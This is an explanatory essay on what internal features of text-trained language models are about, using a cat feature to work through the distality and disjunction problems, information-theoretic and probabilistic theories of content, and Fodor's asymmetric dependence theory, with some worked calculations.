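# The Distal Content Problem: What Features in Text-Trained Models Are About

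## The question and the causal chain behind a feature

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text from very large amounts of writing. Researchers find internal states in them that respond to recognisable subjects, such as cats. The distal content problem is the question of what such a state is about. A model that has received only text has never encountered a cat directly, but cats have affected it through people who saw them and wrote about them. The state that responds to cats could therefore be about the animals or about a nearer cause, such as the word. Philosophers call the nearer causes of a state *proximal* and the farther ones *distal*. They call the problem of saying which cause the state is about the *distality problem*, or sometimes the stopping problem.

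Here, what a state is "about" is its *content*, meaning what it stands for and therefore what would make it correct or incorrect. Asking about content is a narrower question than asking whether a model understands anything or is conscious. A road map has content, and it is wrong if it shows a bridge that collapsed ten years ago, but nobody thinks the map understands roads or has experiences. Several of the arguments below come from people who cared mainly about understanding, so it is easy to confuse content with understanding.

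### How a model comes to have a cat feature

Developers first cut text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's numerical weights to make that token slightly more likely. This process repeats over trillions of words. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call this stage pretraining. In post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

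The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer updates with information from the surrounding text. These numbers, called *activations*, depend on the input, while the model's weights stay the same. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the activations that responds to some recognisable kind of input and affects later computation. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes the usual explanation, *superposition*, which is that a network can hold more features than it has neurons if the features lie along almost perpendicular directions.

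Williams and colleagues also rightly complain that the field uses "feature" for both the component inside the model and the property outside that it responds to. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* and the second the *content*. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples of well-known interpretability papers switching between the two senses. If "feature" refers only to the vehicle, calling something a feature leaves open what its content is.

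Nobody programs a cat feature into a model, so researchers have to find it. One common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, usually a much longer one, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

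The $W$s and $b$s are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes the copy $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero, so a few active entries have to account for each piece of text. Each entry has its own direction in the activations, and many turn out to respond to a single subject each.

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, lists one for cats at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small text model from Google DeepMind. Other language models write the labels. One labelled this feature "references to cats", and another began its label with 'References to "cats" as a singular or plural noun'. The first label could describe a response to animals, while the second describes a response to a part of speech. Neuronpedia's label for a related feature at layer 3, "references to cats or related cat terminology", covers both.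 Newer natural language autoencoders from the AI company Anthropic turn activations into readable text, but a readout containing the word "cat" is ambiguous in the same way.

Researchers who already have a property in mind can use a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict the property from the activations. Millière and Buckner's example is grammatical number. The researcher takes sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, trains the probe on the activations from some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts number correctly on the test sentences, the activations carry that information. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher needs an *intervention*, which means changing the activation directly and seeing how the output changes. If erasing the number information makes the model write verbs that no longer agree with their subjects, the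 model was relying on it.

The same kind of test works for cats. In an interactive explainer, the research group Google PAIR strengthens a feature that is active when a text concerns cats, rebuilds the activation from the altered list and puts it back into the model, which steers the reply towards cats. The feature would behave this way whether it detected the animals or words about them.

### The chain, and four things the feature could be about

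The route from the animal to the feature has six stages:

cats → human perception → human thought → writing → tokens → activations

Suppose a cat sits on a wall. Light from the cat reaches a person's eyes, and the person comes to think that there is a cat on the wall and later writes that down. Software splits the sentence into tokens, and the tokens produce activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give a shorter version of this chain, in which cats cause text about cats and the text causes the activations.

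The chain matters at two times. During training, an enormous number of such sentences shape the weights, which is why the model has a cat feature. Later, a prompt activates the feature. No cat needs to have caused that prompt, since a request for a poem about a cat is enough. A theory of content has to specify which of these histories determines what the feature is about, and how far back along it to go.

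The feature might be about cats, pictures of cats, the word "cat", or what people say and believe about cats. These four candidates sit at different places on the causal chain, and the ones nearer to the text have defenders. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, roughly which words appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a related doubt about probes, which is that the apparent facts about the world they find in activations may be facts about how words are distributed. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, think the evidence that models represent the world is quite strong.

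To choose between the candidates one has to know when each would make the feature wrong. Millière and Buckner treat the capacity for error as what separates a representation from a mere effect. There is a wrinkle here, because a single feature is not a statement. Williams and colleagues point out that features might stand for objects or properties, or for whole facts such as Paris being the capital of France. The cat feature looks like the former kind. It would be active for "cats are mammals" and for "the cat is asleep", and it supplies only the subject. For a feature of this kind, being wrong means being misapplied: it is active on a passage that does not concern what the feature stands for. Suppose that the feature is active on each of these passages:

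| Passage | If about cats | If about cat images | If about the word | If about talk of cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner reports, truly, that the cat has had kittens | right | wrong | right | right |
| A gardener describes "the cat on my lawn", which was a fox | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| "It was raining cats and dogs" | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| A vet notes of a patient that "the Siamese is purring again" | right | wrong | wrong | right |
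| The caption of a cartoon: "this cat has six legs" | wrong | right | right | right |

The gardener's case is the most instructive because everything after the gardener's mistake worked as it should. The sentence is good English, the tokens are faithful to it, and the feature responded as training had shaped it to. If the feature is about cats, it is still wrong, because of a mistake that nothing in the sentence reveals. The idiom also comes up in practice. The picture announcing Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the collection of autoencoders from which the Neuronpedia features come, shows a sentence about a storm "raining cats & dogs" with both animal words highlighted.

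The table shows that cat images are a poor candidate for the feature's content, at least in a text-only model, because the feature would then be wrong about nearly everything it responds to. They become a serious candidate in a *multimodal* model, which also learns from pictures or other non-text data.

Human talk of cats allows a second sort of error, which appears when the feature combines with others. Suppose people generally wrote that cats thrive on milk, but in fact they don't. A model whose internal states linked cats with thriving on milk would then be right about what people write but wrong about cats.

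### Two problems that cross, and a third

The gardener's fox also brings in a different problem. If small foxes at dusk regularly lead, through mistaken gardeners, to an active cat feature, why say that the feature stands for cats and is sometimes wrong? One could as well say that it stands for cats-or-small-foxes and is right every time. This is the *disjunction problem*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, set it beside the distality problem in a diagram where a causal chain crosses a logical one. With cats filled in, it looks like this:

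```
                  cat or small fox
                         ⇑
the cat's mother   →    cat    →   text about the cat   →   active feature
                         ⇑
                    Siamese cat
```

A single arrow means "causes" and a double arrow means "logically implies". Every Siamese cat is a cat, and every cat is a cat or a small fox. Moving up or down changes how broad the content is at one link of the causal chain, and moving left or right changes the link. This is why the philosopher Karen Neander, as Roche and Sober report, calls disjunction the vertical problem and distality the horizontal problem.

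Solving one problem need not solve the other. A theory might exclude foxes by counting only what causes the state in normal conditions. But a cat and a sentence both cause the feature in normal conditions, so the theory would not determine which of them the feature is about.

Roche and Sober also split each problem into two questions, what *makes it the case* that a state has a certain content and what would count as *evidence* that it does. They answer only versions of the second, using a statistical criterion for choosing between models. Correlation, structural resemblance and training history are proposed answers to the first. An experiment on a text-trained model can support the claim that a feature is about cats rather than the word "cat" only when combined with an answer of this kind.

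A further question is which property of the object the state represents. When a frog snaps at a passing fly, its neural state may be about the thing in the air rather than the frog's retina, but the state could still represent that thing as a fly, as food, or as something small, dark and moving. (Goldstein and Levinstein report that Neander's answer for toads is small, dark and moving.) Some of these choices fall on Roche and Sober's vertical line, since if all flies are dark, "dark object" is a weaker content than "fly". Others do not, since "food" and "dark object" do not imply each other. The same choice arises for the cat feature, which could represent a cat, a household pet or a furry thing with whiskers, and none of those is closer to the text than the others.

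### A dog on the retina and a cat on the page

The distality problem is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* poses it for a person looking at a dog. The dog causes a pattern on the retina, which causes a brain state. The problem is to explain why the brain state means *dog* and not *retinal projection of a dog*. Hearing a dog raises the same problem, because the bark, the vibrating eardrum and a small bone in the inner ear are all part of the causal chain. Philosophers agree that people think about dogs, so a theory that implies they think about their retinas must be wrong. There is no agreed answer for language models against which to check a theory.

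The links also differ. Unlike a retinal pattern caused by a dog, the word "cat" stands for cats by convention. The Stanford entry calls this *derived* meaning, the kind that "%" has because people use it to mean percent. So the chain from cats to a model passes through items that already have content, first the writer's thought and then the writer's sentence. A feature might be about the sentence as a string of marks, or it might somehow take on what the sentence is about, a possibility with no counterpart in the eye.

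Text is also produced without its subject present far more often than a retinal image is. People routinely write "cat" with no cat present, whereas it takes a good stuffed dog or a trick of the light to produce the retinal image of a dog with no dog there. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) treats this as a significant hurdle for the view that features track things by tracking words, because so much talk concerns what is absent, past, future or invented. The Stanford entry includes the awkward case of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can trigger a person's dog state when no dog is present. A causal theorist wants to exclude such questions from the causes that fix content, but in a text-only model every activation of the cat feature comes from something like the Fido question.

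Against this, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that a link through other people's language is no different from many of the links people have to what they talk about. People alive today can think about Napoleon only because of words, pictures and relics. That seems right, so mediation by text cannot by itself disqualify a model. But people who read about Napoleon have already encountered men, hats and horses directly, while a text-only model has been trained only on text.

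### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) illustrates this lack with a thought experiment. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each definition only leads you to more characters you can't read. If you already speak another language, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their knowledge of the world. If Chinese is to be your first language and the dictionary is all you have, Harnad thinks the task is impossible. A follow-up, *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), specifies that the regress stops if the learner knows enough of the defining words by some other means, and examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be. A text-only model appears to have no such vocabulary.

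As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes, Harnad aimed the argument at symbolic AI, programs that manipulate tokens by explicit rules. Harnad proposed neural networks as part of the solution. A network would learn to recognize horses from the patterns they cast on the eye, and so tie the word "horse" to the animal. A language model is a neural network, so the argument as stated does not apply to it. But it receives tokens rather than patterns from the eye, and Millière and Buckner judge that a model trained only on text appears to be in a similar predicament.

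In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) updated the argument for systems that learn statistics. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies very well, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O handles small talk well, but then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that in reply to similar messages. When a bear attacks A, who begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks, O cannot help.

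Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend by them. Williams applies the story to representation. O surely has internal states that respond to the signal "coconut", but the intuition is that O cannot represent coconuts. On that view, O's states represent nothing further back in the causal chain than the cable, and by the same reasoning the cat feature would be about text.

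The story has proved a poor forecast of what text-trained systems could do. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests. Many leading models, however, have learned from images and human ratings as well as text. Good replies do not settle what O's states are about, but much of the story's force came from bad ones. Without them, the story depends on the assumption that a state cannot be about a thing its owner has never encountered and could not pick out. Goldstein and Levinstein reject that assumption. They argue that scientists form hypotheses about microscopic things they cannot observe by studying the patterns those things leave behind, and that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort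 of world produces such messages. They have no strong judgment about what O represents, and they concede that direct evidence of language models forming explicit hypotheses of this kind is limited. Other critics of the argument hold that training itself can connect a state to the world.

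## What correlation and information pick out

The simplest connection that training can create between a state and the world is statistical. After training, the cat feature is active far more often on text that cats helped to cause than on other text. When the feature is active, it is therefore more likely that a cat helped to cause the text, much as seeing smoke makes a fire more likely. Several philosophers have tried to explain content by this relation alone.

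### From certainty to the best correlation

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a famous early version in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On Dretske's account a state $R$ carries the information that $S$ when, given certain background conditions,

$$P(S\mid R)=1\quad\text{and}\quad P(S)<1$$

Here $P(S\mid R)$ is the probability of $S$ given that $R$ occurs. So $R$ has to guarantee $S$, and $S$ must not have been certain without $R$. The content is roughly the most specific thing that the state guarantees.

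Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, points out that experimenters never measure a probability of 1 between a neural response and a stimulus. If carrying information requires that certainty, no measured response carries information about anything. The requirement also rules out error, since a state that never occurs without its content can never be wrong. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, explain that Dretske tried to make room for mistakes by separating a learning period, in which error is impossible, from the time after it. A state that guaranteed the presence of a cat during learning could later occur in error when a fox appears. But the same difficulties seem to return within the learning period, and for a language model they certainly do, because its learning period is pretraining, and the pretraining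 text is full of cartoon cats, mistaken gardeners and figures of speech.

Later theories give up certainty and compare probabilities instead. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. Artiga and Sebastián write the theory as two inequalities. A state $R_i$ represents $S_i$ if, for every rival cause $S_j$ and every rival state $R_j$,

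$$P(R_i\mid S_i)>P(R_i\mid S_j)\quad\text{and}\quad P(S_i\mid R_i)>P(S_i\mid R_j)$$

The first inequality compares possible causes of one state. If cats activate the cat feature more reliably than foxes do, cats beat foxes. The second compares states: an active mammal feature is some evidence of a cat, but an active cat feature is better evidence. (The philosopher Rosa Cao, in a published reply to Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, objects that Usher offered these as separate accounts of two kinds of content, and applied them to a list of objects fixed in advance.)

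In Eliasmith's version, the meaning of a neural response is determined by the causes it statistically depends on most across all stimulus conditions, which leaves room for error. One neuron in the blowfly responds to horizontal motion, but it also fires if an experimenter flashes still stimuli in quick succession, which gives an illusion of movement. For Eliasmith, the neuron then refers to the flashes, because its firing depends on them on that occasion. It still means that something is moving, because it depends most on velocity across all conditions, and so it misrepresents the flashes. The gardener's fox would be a similar case, as long as the feature depends most on cats overall.

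### Why the nearest link wins

Unfortunately for this approach, the feature depends more on something else. The usual measure of statistical dependence is *mutual information*:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two are independent and at most one bit when both are yes-or-no variables.

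Take a shortened causal chain with four yes-or-no links: there is a cat, someone talks of a cat, a cat token appears in the text, and the feature is active. Suppose that each link affects the later ones only through the next. Then anyone who knows whether the token appeared learns nothing more about the feature by asking what was said or whether there was a cat. Under that condition a standard theorem, the *data processing inequality*, gives

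$$I(\text{cat};\text{feature})\;\le\; I(\text{talk};\text{feature})\;\le\; I(\text{token};\text{feature})$$

The proof is short. One can divide the information that talk and token jointly carry about the feature in two ways:

$$I(\text{token};\text{feature})+I(\text{talk};\text{feature}\mid\text{token})=I(\text{talk};\text{feature})+I(\text{token};\text{feature}\mid\text{talk})$$

The second term on the left is the information talk adds about the feature once the token is known, which is zero. No term can be negative, so the token shares at least as much information with the feature as the talk does. By the same reasoning, the talk shares at least as much information with the feature as the cat does. Each step in the chain can preserve or lose information about the cat, but no later step can restore what an earlier one lost.

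Suppose a cat is present half the time, and each link in the chain differs from the one before it 10% of the time, whether the earlier one is present or absent. The token then agrees with the feature in 90% of cases. Talk agrees with the feature when both steps between them are correct or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. The cat is one step further away and agrees with the feature in 75.6% of cases. With even odds and a disagreement rate of $e$, the shared information is $1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits.

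| Link | Agreement with the feature | Information shared with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Talk | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| Cat | 75.6% | 0.20 bits |

This feature is about the token by the highest-dependence standard. Usher's first inequality gives the same result, because the feature is active in 90% of cases where the token appears and only 75.6% of cases where there is a cat.

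For a text-only model, the true figures for cats are surely worse. Most cats are never written about, so any given cat is very unlikely to activate the feature, whereas a picture-book sentence about a cat may activate it nearly every time. The full preceding text determines whether the feature is active, so the feature can track that text without error.

The word "cat" is only part of the text, however. If the feature is active on "the Siamese is purring again", then some of the influence of cats reaches it without passing through that word, and the inequality no longer guarantees that the feature shares at least as much information with the word as with cats. A good cat feature could share more information with the presence of cats as a subject than with the word "cat", though not more than with the complete set of passages that activate it.

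### The objection, and four ways round it

Artiga and Sebastián call this the *wrong distality attribution problem*. Their example is the fusiform face area, a part of the human brain that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Activity there depends on faces, but it normally depends more closely on earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes. A theory on which a state represents whatever it depends on most would therefore give a definite but wrong answer, that the face area represents the thalamus. A cruder theory, on which a state represents everything it makes more probable, would be vague, because activity in the eye's light receptors raises the probability that it is sunny, that the person is awake and that the shops are open.

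If a feature is about whatever it depends on most closely, then a language model's features are about the model's own activations rather than text. A feature at layer 12, for example, depends on the activations at layer 11 more closely than on anything outside the model, so by this standard it is about layer 11. We need a further reason to say that it is about text, just as we do to say that it is about cats.

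Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, grants that a state's highest dependence is probably with another internal state, so he rules out any cause that falls under the computational description of the system. Artiga and Sebastián reply that on a common view computations operate on representations, so one would need to know which states represent what before applying the rule. They add that the rule excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other brain states. It also excludes too little, because light and "face-looking things" lie outside the head and so remain candidates. For the cat feature, the rule would exclude layer 11 but not the text.

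Another solution is to restrict what can count as content. The philosopher Robert Rupert's theory allows only natural kinds, roughly the kinds that science finds useful. Cats presumably qualify and passages that mention cats presumably don't, so the theory would give the answer "cats", but only by excluding the alternatives. Artiga and Sebastián object that if neural states and photons count as natural kinds, the problem returns, and if they don't, the theory makes it impossible to represent things that people do represent. Likewise, if words and commas aren't natural kinds, a model could have no feature about them.

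Cao replies that vision produces the same high-level state from very different patterns of light, so any one pattern may predict the state less well than the object does. Dretske used the same idea in 1981. In the textual case, the errors in many reports of one cat could average out, leaving a feature that correlates better with the cat than with any single report. Sebastián and Artiga answer that the state will still correlate at least as well with the *disjunction* of the nearer states (the occurrence of at least one of them) as with the object. Roche and Sober make the same point against Dretske.

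The philosopher Dan Ryder, also responding to Sebastián and Artiga, found a similar pattern with combinations of brain states. Sebastián and Artiga had argued that a brain state for red moving objects would correlate better with an earlier state for motion than with the objects themselves. Ryder replied that this fails if many moving things aren't red, but that the argument works if it uses the motion and redness states together. Sebastián and Artiga accepted the correction.

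So each time a distal cause beats a nearer one, a more inclusive description of the nearer link beats the distal cause. "One of these forty thousand passages" may be a silly thing for a state to be about, but as Ryder observes, purely informational principles give no reason to exclude such candidates. A state for squares carries better information about squares in good light than about squares in general. If the theorist has to exclude "squares in good light" by hand, the choice of candidates does much to determine what the state is about.

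Roche and Sober offer a principled objection to long disjunctions in their work on evidence for false beliefs. Suppose ten retinal states can each trigger a frog's fly state. A model on which flies cause the state needs one adjustable number, whereas a model that gives each retinal state its own effect needs ten. Their criterion scores a model by its fit and subtracts a point for each adjustable number. If the data have a probability of 1/10 on the fitted fly model and 9/10 on the fitted retinal model, the scores are about −3.3 and −10.1, so the fly model should predict new data better. But if a theorist assumes that all ten retinal states have the same effect, the retinal model needs only one adjustable number and its score rises to −1.1, above the fly model's. The argument therefore depends on how much the nearer causes differ in their effects. It also concerns only the evidence that a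 state has a certain content, not what gives the state that content.

Artiga and Sebastián prefer to appeal to functions, since a state may correlate best with something near while having the function of representing something farther away. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that misrepresentation can be explained without functions. Even if he is right, an account that explains error may still fail to pick out the right link in the causal chain. And if a function can override the stronger correlation, it is unclear what the correlation contributes.

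### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober systematically tested whether a cleverer formula would do better, focusing on what they call purely probabilistic causal theories. Such a theory may use only a list of candidate causes and the probabilities connecting them with the state. It may not appeal to functions, or to anything like Karen Neander's asymmetry, in which a state responds to a distant cause by responding to a nearer one, and not the reverse.

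The standard for passing was deliberately low. For the disjunction problem, a theory needed at least one assignment of probabilities that made the content "cat" rather than "small fox" or "cat or small fox", even though the state sometimes occurs with each animal. For the distality problem, it needed at least one assignment that made the content a middle link in a causal chain, such as the cat, rather than an earlier cause (the cat's mother) or a later one (the text). Each cause in the chain had to raise the probability of its effects and act only through the links in between. The probabilities could differ between the two problems and did not have to be realistic.

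The eight theories form four pairs. In each pair, one theory goes from the state $B$ to the candidate $X$, and the other goes from $X$ to $B$. Two of the eight are equivalent, so they share a row below.

| The content of $B$ is the $X$ for which | Can solve disjunction | Can solve distality |
|---|---|---|
| $P(X\mid B)=1$ | no | no |
| $P(B\mid X)=1$ | yes | no |
| $B$ raises the probability of $X$ (equivalently, $X$ raises that of $B$) | yes | no |
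| $P(X\mid B)$ is highest | no | yes |
| $P(B\mid X)$ is highest | yes | no |
| $P(X\mid B)-P(X)$ is highest | yes | no |
| $P(B\mid X)-P(B)$ is highest | yes | no |

The failure in the fifth row is easy to see. If cats affect the feature only through the token, then

$$P(\text{feature}\mid\text{cat})=P(\text{token}\mid\text{cat})\,P(\text{feature}\mid\text{token})+P(\text{no token}\mid\text{cat})\,P(\text{feature}\mid\text{no token})$$

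This is an average of a high number and a low one, so it can't exceed the high one, which belongs to the token.

Only the fourth theory can pick out a middle link in the causal chain, and it relies on base rates to do so. In Roche and Sober's example, the state raises the probability of the nearer cause by more, but the middle cause is still more probable given the state (0.676 against 0.632) because it was more common to begin with. But the theory cannot exclude foxes, because "cat or small fox" is always at least as probable as "cat", and strictly more probable if foxes ever trigger the state.

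The hybrids join two or more of these conditions, 120 with "and" and 120 with "or". None of them solves both the distality problem and the disjunction problem, even when the fourth theory is meant to handle distality and another is meant to handle disjunction. An "and" hybrid rejects whatever any of its parts rejects, and an "or" hybrid accepts whatever any of its parts accepts, so the parts' failures carry over to the hybrid.

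Roche and Sober consider three responses. Weakening the theories, so that each gives only a necessary or only a sufficient condition for content, does not help. Nor does replacing their measures with the statistician's correlation coefficient or with mutual information. The coefficient always favours the nearest link, and the data processing inequality ensures that mutual information never favours a farther one. The third response, which they think has some promise, is to look for another measure of how strongly a state supports a hypothesis. They found one that passes both tests:

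$$P(X\mid B)^2-P(X)^2$$

Roche and Sober don't propose the formula as the truth about content. It has no independent motivation, since one could as well have used cubes, and it fails a stricter disjunction test in which both rival causes raise the probability of the state. The gardener's case is like that if foxes at dusk make an active cat feature more likely. The formula also doesn't help with the worked example above, where it gives the token 0.56, the talk 0.42 and the cat 0.32. It does show that no general proof rules out every purely probabilistic theory, and Roche and Sober want the search to continue. For now, the formula is a weak basis for saying that a feature is about cats.

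### What a probe's accuracy shows

Probes measure the same relation that these theories rely on, so a probe can detect cats accurately from a feature that only tracks the text. Suppose researchers train a probe to tell from a model's activations whether there was a cat, and every step in the worked example has a 1% error rate instead of 10%. A feature that copied only the token, with that 1% error, would agree with the token 99% of the time, with the talk 98% and with the cat 97.1%. A probe that read this feature would be right about the cat 97% of the time because the text was reliable. The more faithfully people write about the world, the less a high score can distinguish a feature about the world from a feature about the writing.

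The researcher's choice of label adds to the risk. Eliasmith describes a neuroscientist who shows a monkey a face turned 45 degrees, sees a neuron fire, and reports that the neuron represents a face at 45 degrees. The neuroscientist gets the angle from knowing the picture. Given the lighting, the firing might be better evidence of a face at 50 degrees, and Eliasmith would count that as the content. A probe runs in the direction Eliasmith recommends, from the internal state to the world, but someone still has to decide whether to label the training passages "cat present" or "text reports a cat". If both labels pick out the same passages, the resulting probes will be the same.

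A high score is still informative, because the model could easily have failed to keep the information in a form the probe could read. But if a second probe trained on the textual property scores higher, that doesn't show that the feature is about text. A full enough description of the text will match or beat the worldly property whatever the feature is about, just as the thalamus does for faces.

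Cases where the text and the world disagree are more informative, but only if something in the input could reveal the disagreement. Probing the gardener's sentence on its own does not help, because the sentence produces the same activations whether the animal was a cat or a fox.

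## When one cause depends on another

Correlation measures how strong each connection is, but not whether one connection depends on another. A fox can activate the cat feature only because a gardener mistakes it for a cat and writes "cat". If cats had no connection with the feature, it seems, foxes would have none either. But if gardeners learned to recognise foxes, foxes would stop activating the feature this way and cats would still activate it. Several philosophers have tried to use this kind of one-way dependence to identify what a state is about.

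### Fodor's conditions

Jerry Fodor proposed the best-known theory of this kind, *asymmetric dependence*, in 1987. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a state means *cat* if:

1. it is a law that cats cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because cats do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence is simultaneous, so that breaking the law about cats at a given moment would break the others at that same moment.

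To "break" a law here is to imagine a situation in which it no longer holds.

Fodor was mainly trying to solve the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to address. His theory also handles the Fido question, since the question triggers a person's dog state only because dogs can trigger that state. The theory could extend to a text-only model, but only if sentences activate the model's cat feature because cats do.

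Even the fox case is complicated, because cats and foxes both reach the cat feature through sentences containing "cat". The philosopher Robert Cummins discusses a similar case in *Covariance II*, in which shrews trigger a person's mouse state because they look like mice. For the fox link to depend on the cat link, we have to imagine that sentences containing "cat" stop activating the feature, which breaks both links. For the cat link to be independent of the fox link, we have to imagine that gardeners stop writing "cat" about foxes, which breaks only the fox link. Using the same break for both animals doesn't give the asymmetry. Cummins admits he has no decisive reply to someone who simply stipulates a different break for each case, but he doubts that the result would still explain why the state means what it does.

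### The sensory projection objection

The shared route causes worse trouble for the distality problem. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs affect a person's dog state through a single visual pattern, the dog look. Dogs cause the look, and the look causes the state. There are then two places to break the connection between dogs and the state:

| What changes | Do dogs still cause the state? | Does the dog look still cause it? |
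|---|---|---|
| Dogs come to look different | no | yes |
| The person stops responding to the dog look | no | no |

The second row shows that dogs cannot cause the state unless the dog look does, while the first shows that the look can cause it even when dogs do not. So the law about dogs depends on the law about the look, but not the reverse. The dependence is also simultaneous, since dogs lose their effect as soon as the look does. All three of Fodor's conditions therefore favour the dog look over the dog.

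Fodor used the same pattern to explain why the word "smoke" means smoke rather than fire. If fires stopped producing smoke, people would still say "smoke" when they saw some, but if smoke no longer prompted the word, fires wouldn't either. This correctly rules out fire as the meaning. But a dog causes the state through the dog look, just as a fire causes the word through smoke, so by the same reasoning the state would be about the dog look rather than the dog.

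*Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) challenges Fodor's two reasons for thinking that the theory does not lead to proximal contents. Replying that dogs have many looks, as well as barks and smells, only replaces this problem with another. If barking stopped triggering the state, dogs would still trigger it by sight, so the law about dogs does not depend on the law about barks. If dogs lost all their usual looks and sounds, those looks and sounds would still trigger the state, so the laws about them do not depend on the law about dogs. The theory therefore gives the state no meaning, because there is no law on which all the others depend.

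Treating all the looks and sounds together as one cause would restore a fundamental law, because if none of them triggered the state, dogs would not trigger it either. But the state would then be about a long disjunction of looks and sounds, the same alternative that correlation could not rule out.

### What happens when people rename cats

Suppose that people start calling cats "mips" and use "cat" for foxes instead, while a stored model stays unchanged. The sentence "the cat is asleep" still activates the model's cat feature, even though the writer now means a fox. Cats no longer activate the feature through the word "cat", but the word still does. If an engineer instead edited the weights so that "cat" had no effect on the feature, cats would lose that route too. The link from cats to the feature through the word therefore depends on the link from the word to the feature, but not the reverse,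 as with dogs and the dog look.

It is not the only route, so cats would keep some influence through passages such as the one about the purring Siamese. To remove that influence completely, people would have to change everything they write about cats. The feature is therefore more like the realistic dog state, which responds to many looks and sounds. Under Fodor's theory, the feature then either has no content or is about the disjunction of all the passages that activate it.

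Another objection to Fodor's theory is especially pressing for language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that microelectrodes could presumably trigger a person's dog state whether or not dogs could. Researchers routinely do the equivalent in a model when they strengthen a feature by hand. The effect of setting the cat feature to a high value does not depend on any law about cats or sentences. If such interventions count among the feature's causes, then under Fodor's theory, no feature that researchers can steer has content. A defender of the theory would have to exclude them as causes without assuming which causes matter to meaning.

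Suppose developers train a new model from scratch on the changed writing, where "mip" appears alongside kittens, vets and purring, and "cat" appears alongside dens and stolen chickens. The new model would presumably have a feature that is active on passages about mips, and the word "cat" would activate a different one. Cats would still be connected to a feature of the old kind, through a new word. The word "cat" would have lost its connection to that kind of feature because people no longer used it for cats. On this test, the word's effect depends on the animals, which is the direction of dependence a defender of distal content wants.

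The two results differ because only retraining changes the weights. Renaming cats changes what people put into the stored model, but not how it responds to a given input. Retraining on the new writing also changes how the model responds.

Retraining separates cats from the word "cat" as candidates for what the feature is about, but it does not separate cats from human talk of cats. If cats had never existed, probably nobody would have written about them, and training would have produced no cat feature. But people might have written about cats anyway, as they do about dragons. A model trained on the same text would then have had the same feature, even though cats did not exist.

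### What simultaneity excludes

Fodor's simultaneity requirement rules out the retraining result. When people rename cats, the stored model keeps responding to "cat" unless someone retrains it, so the dependence comes about through learning over time.

Fodor had a good reason for the requirement. In Pavlov's experiments, a bell made a dog salivate only because food had done so first, but salivation does not mean *food*. Anyone who allowed dependence through learning would have to explain why it creates meaning in some cases and not in this one. Cummins calls the requirement rather ad hoc, but also describes a case that causes trouble for the theory if the requirement is dropped. Broomhilda's tribe needs a mouse for a potion, though perhaps nobody has seen one for generations. She learns to catch one by practising on shrews. Her internal state would not respond to shrews if the tribe had not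 wanted mice, and it would not respond to mice if she had not practised on shrews. Each connection depends on the other, so under the theory the state means *shrew or mouse*, but Cummins thinks it plainly means *mouse*.

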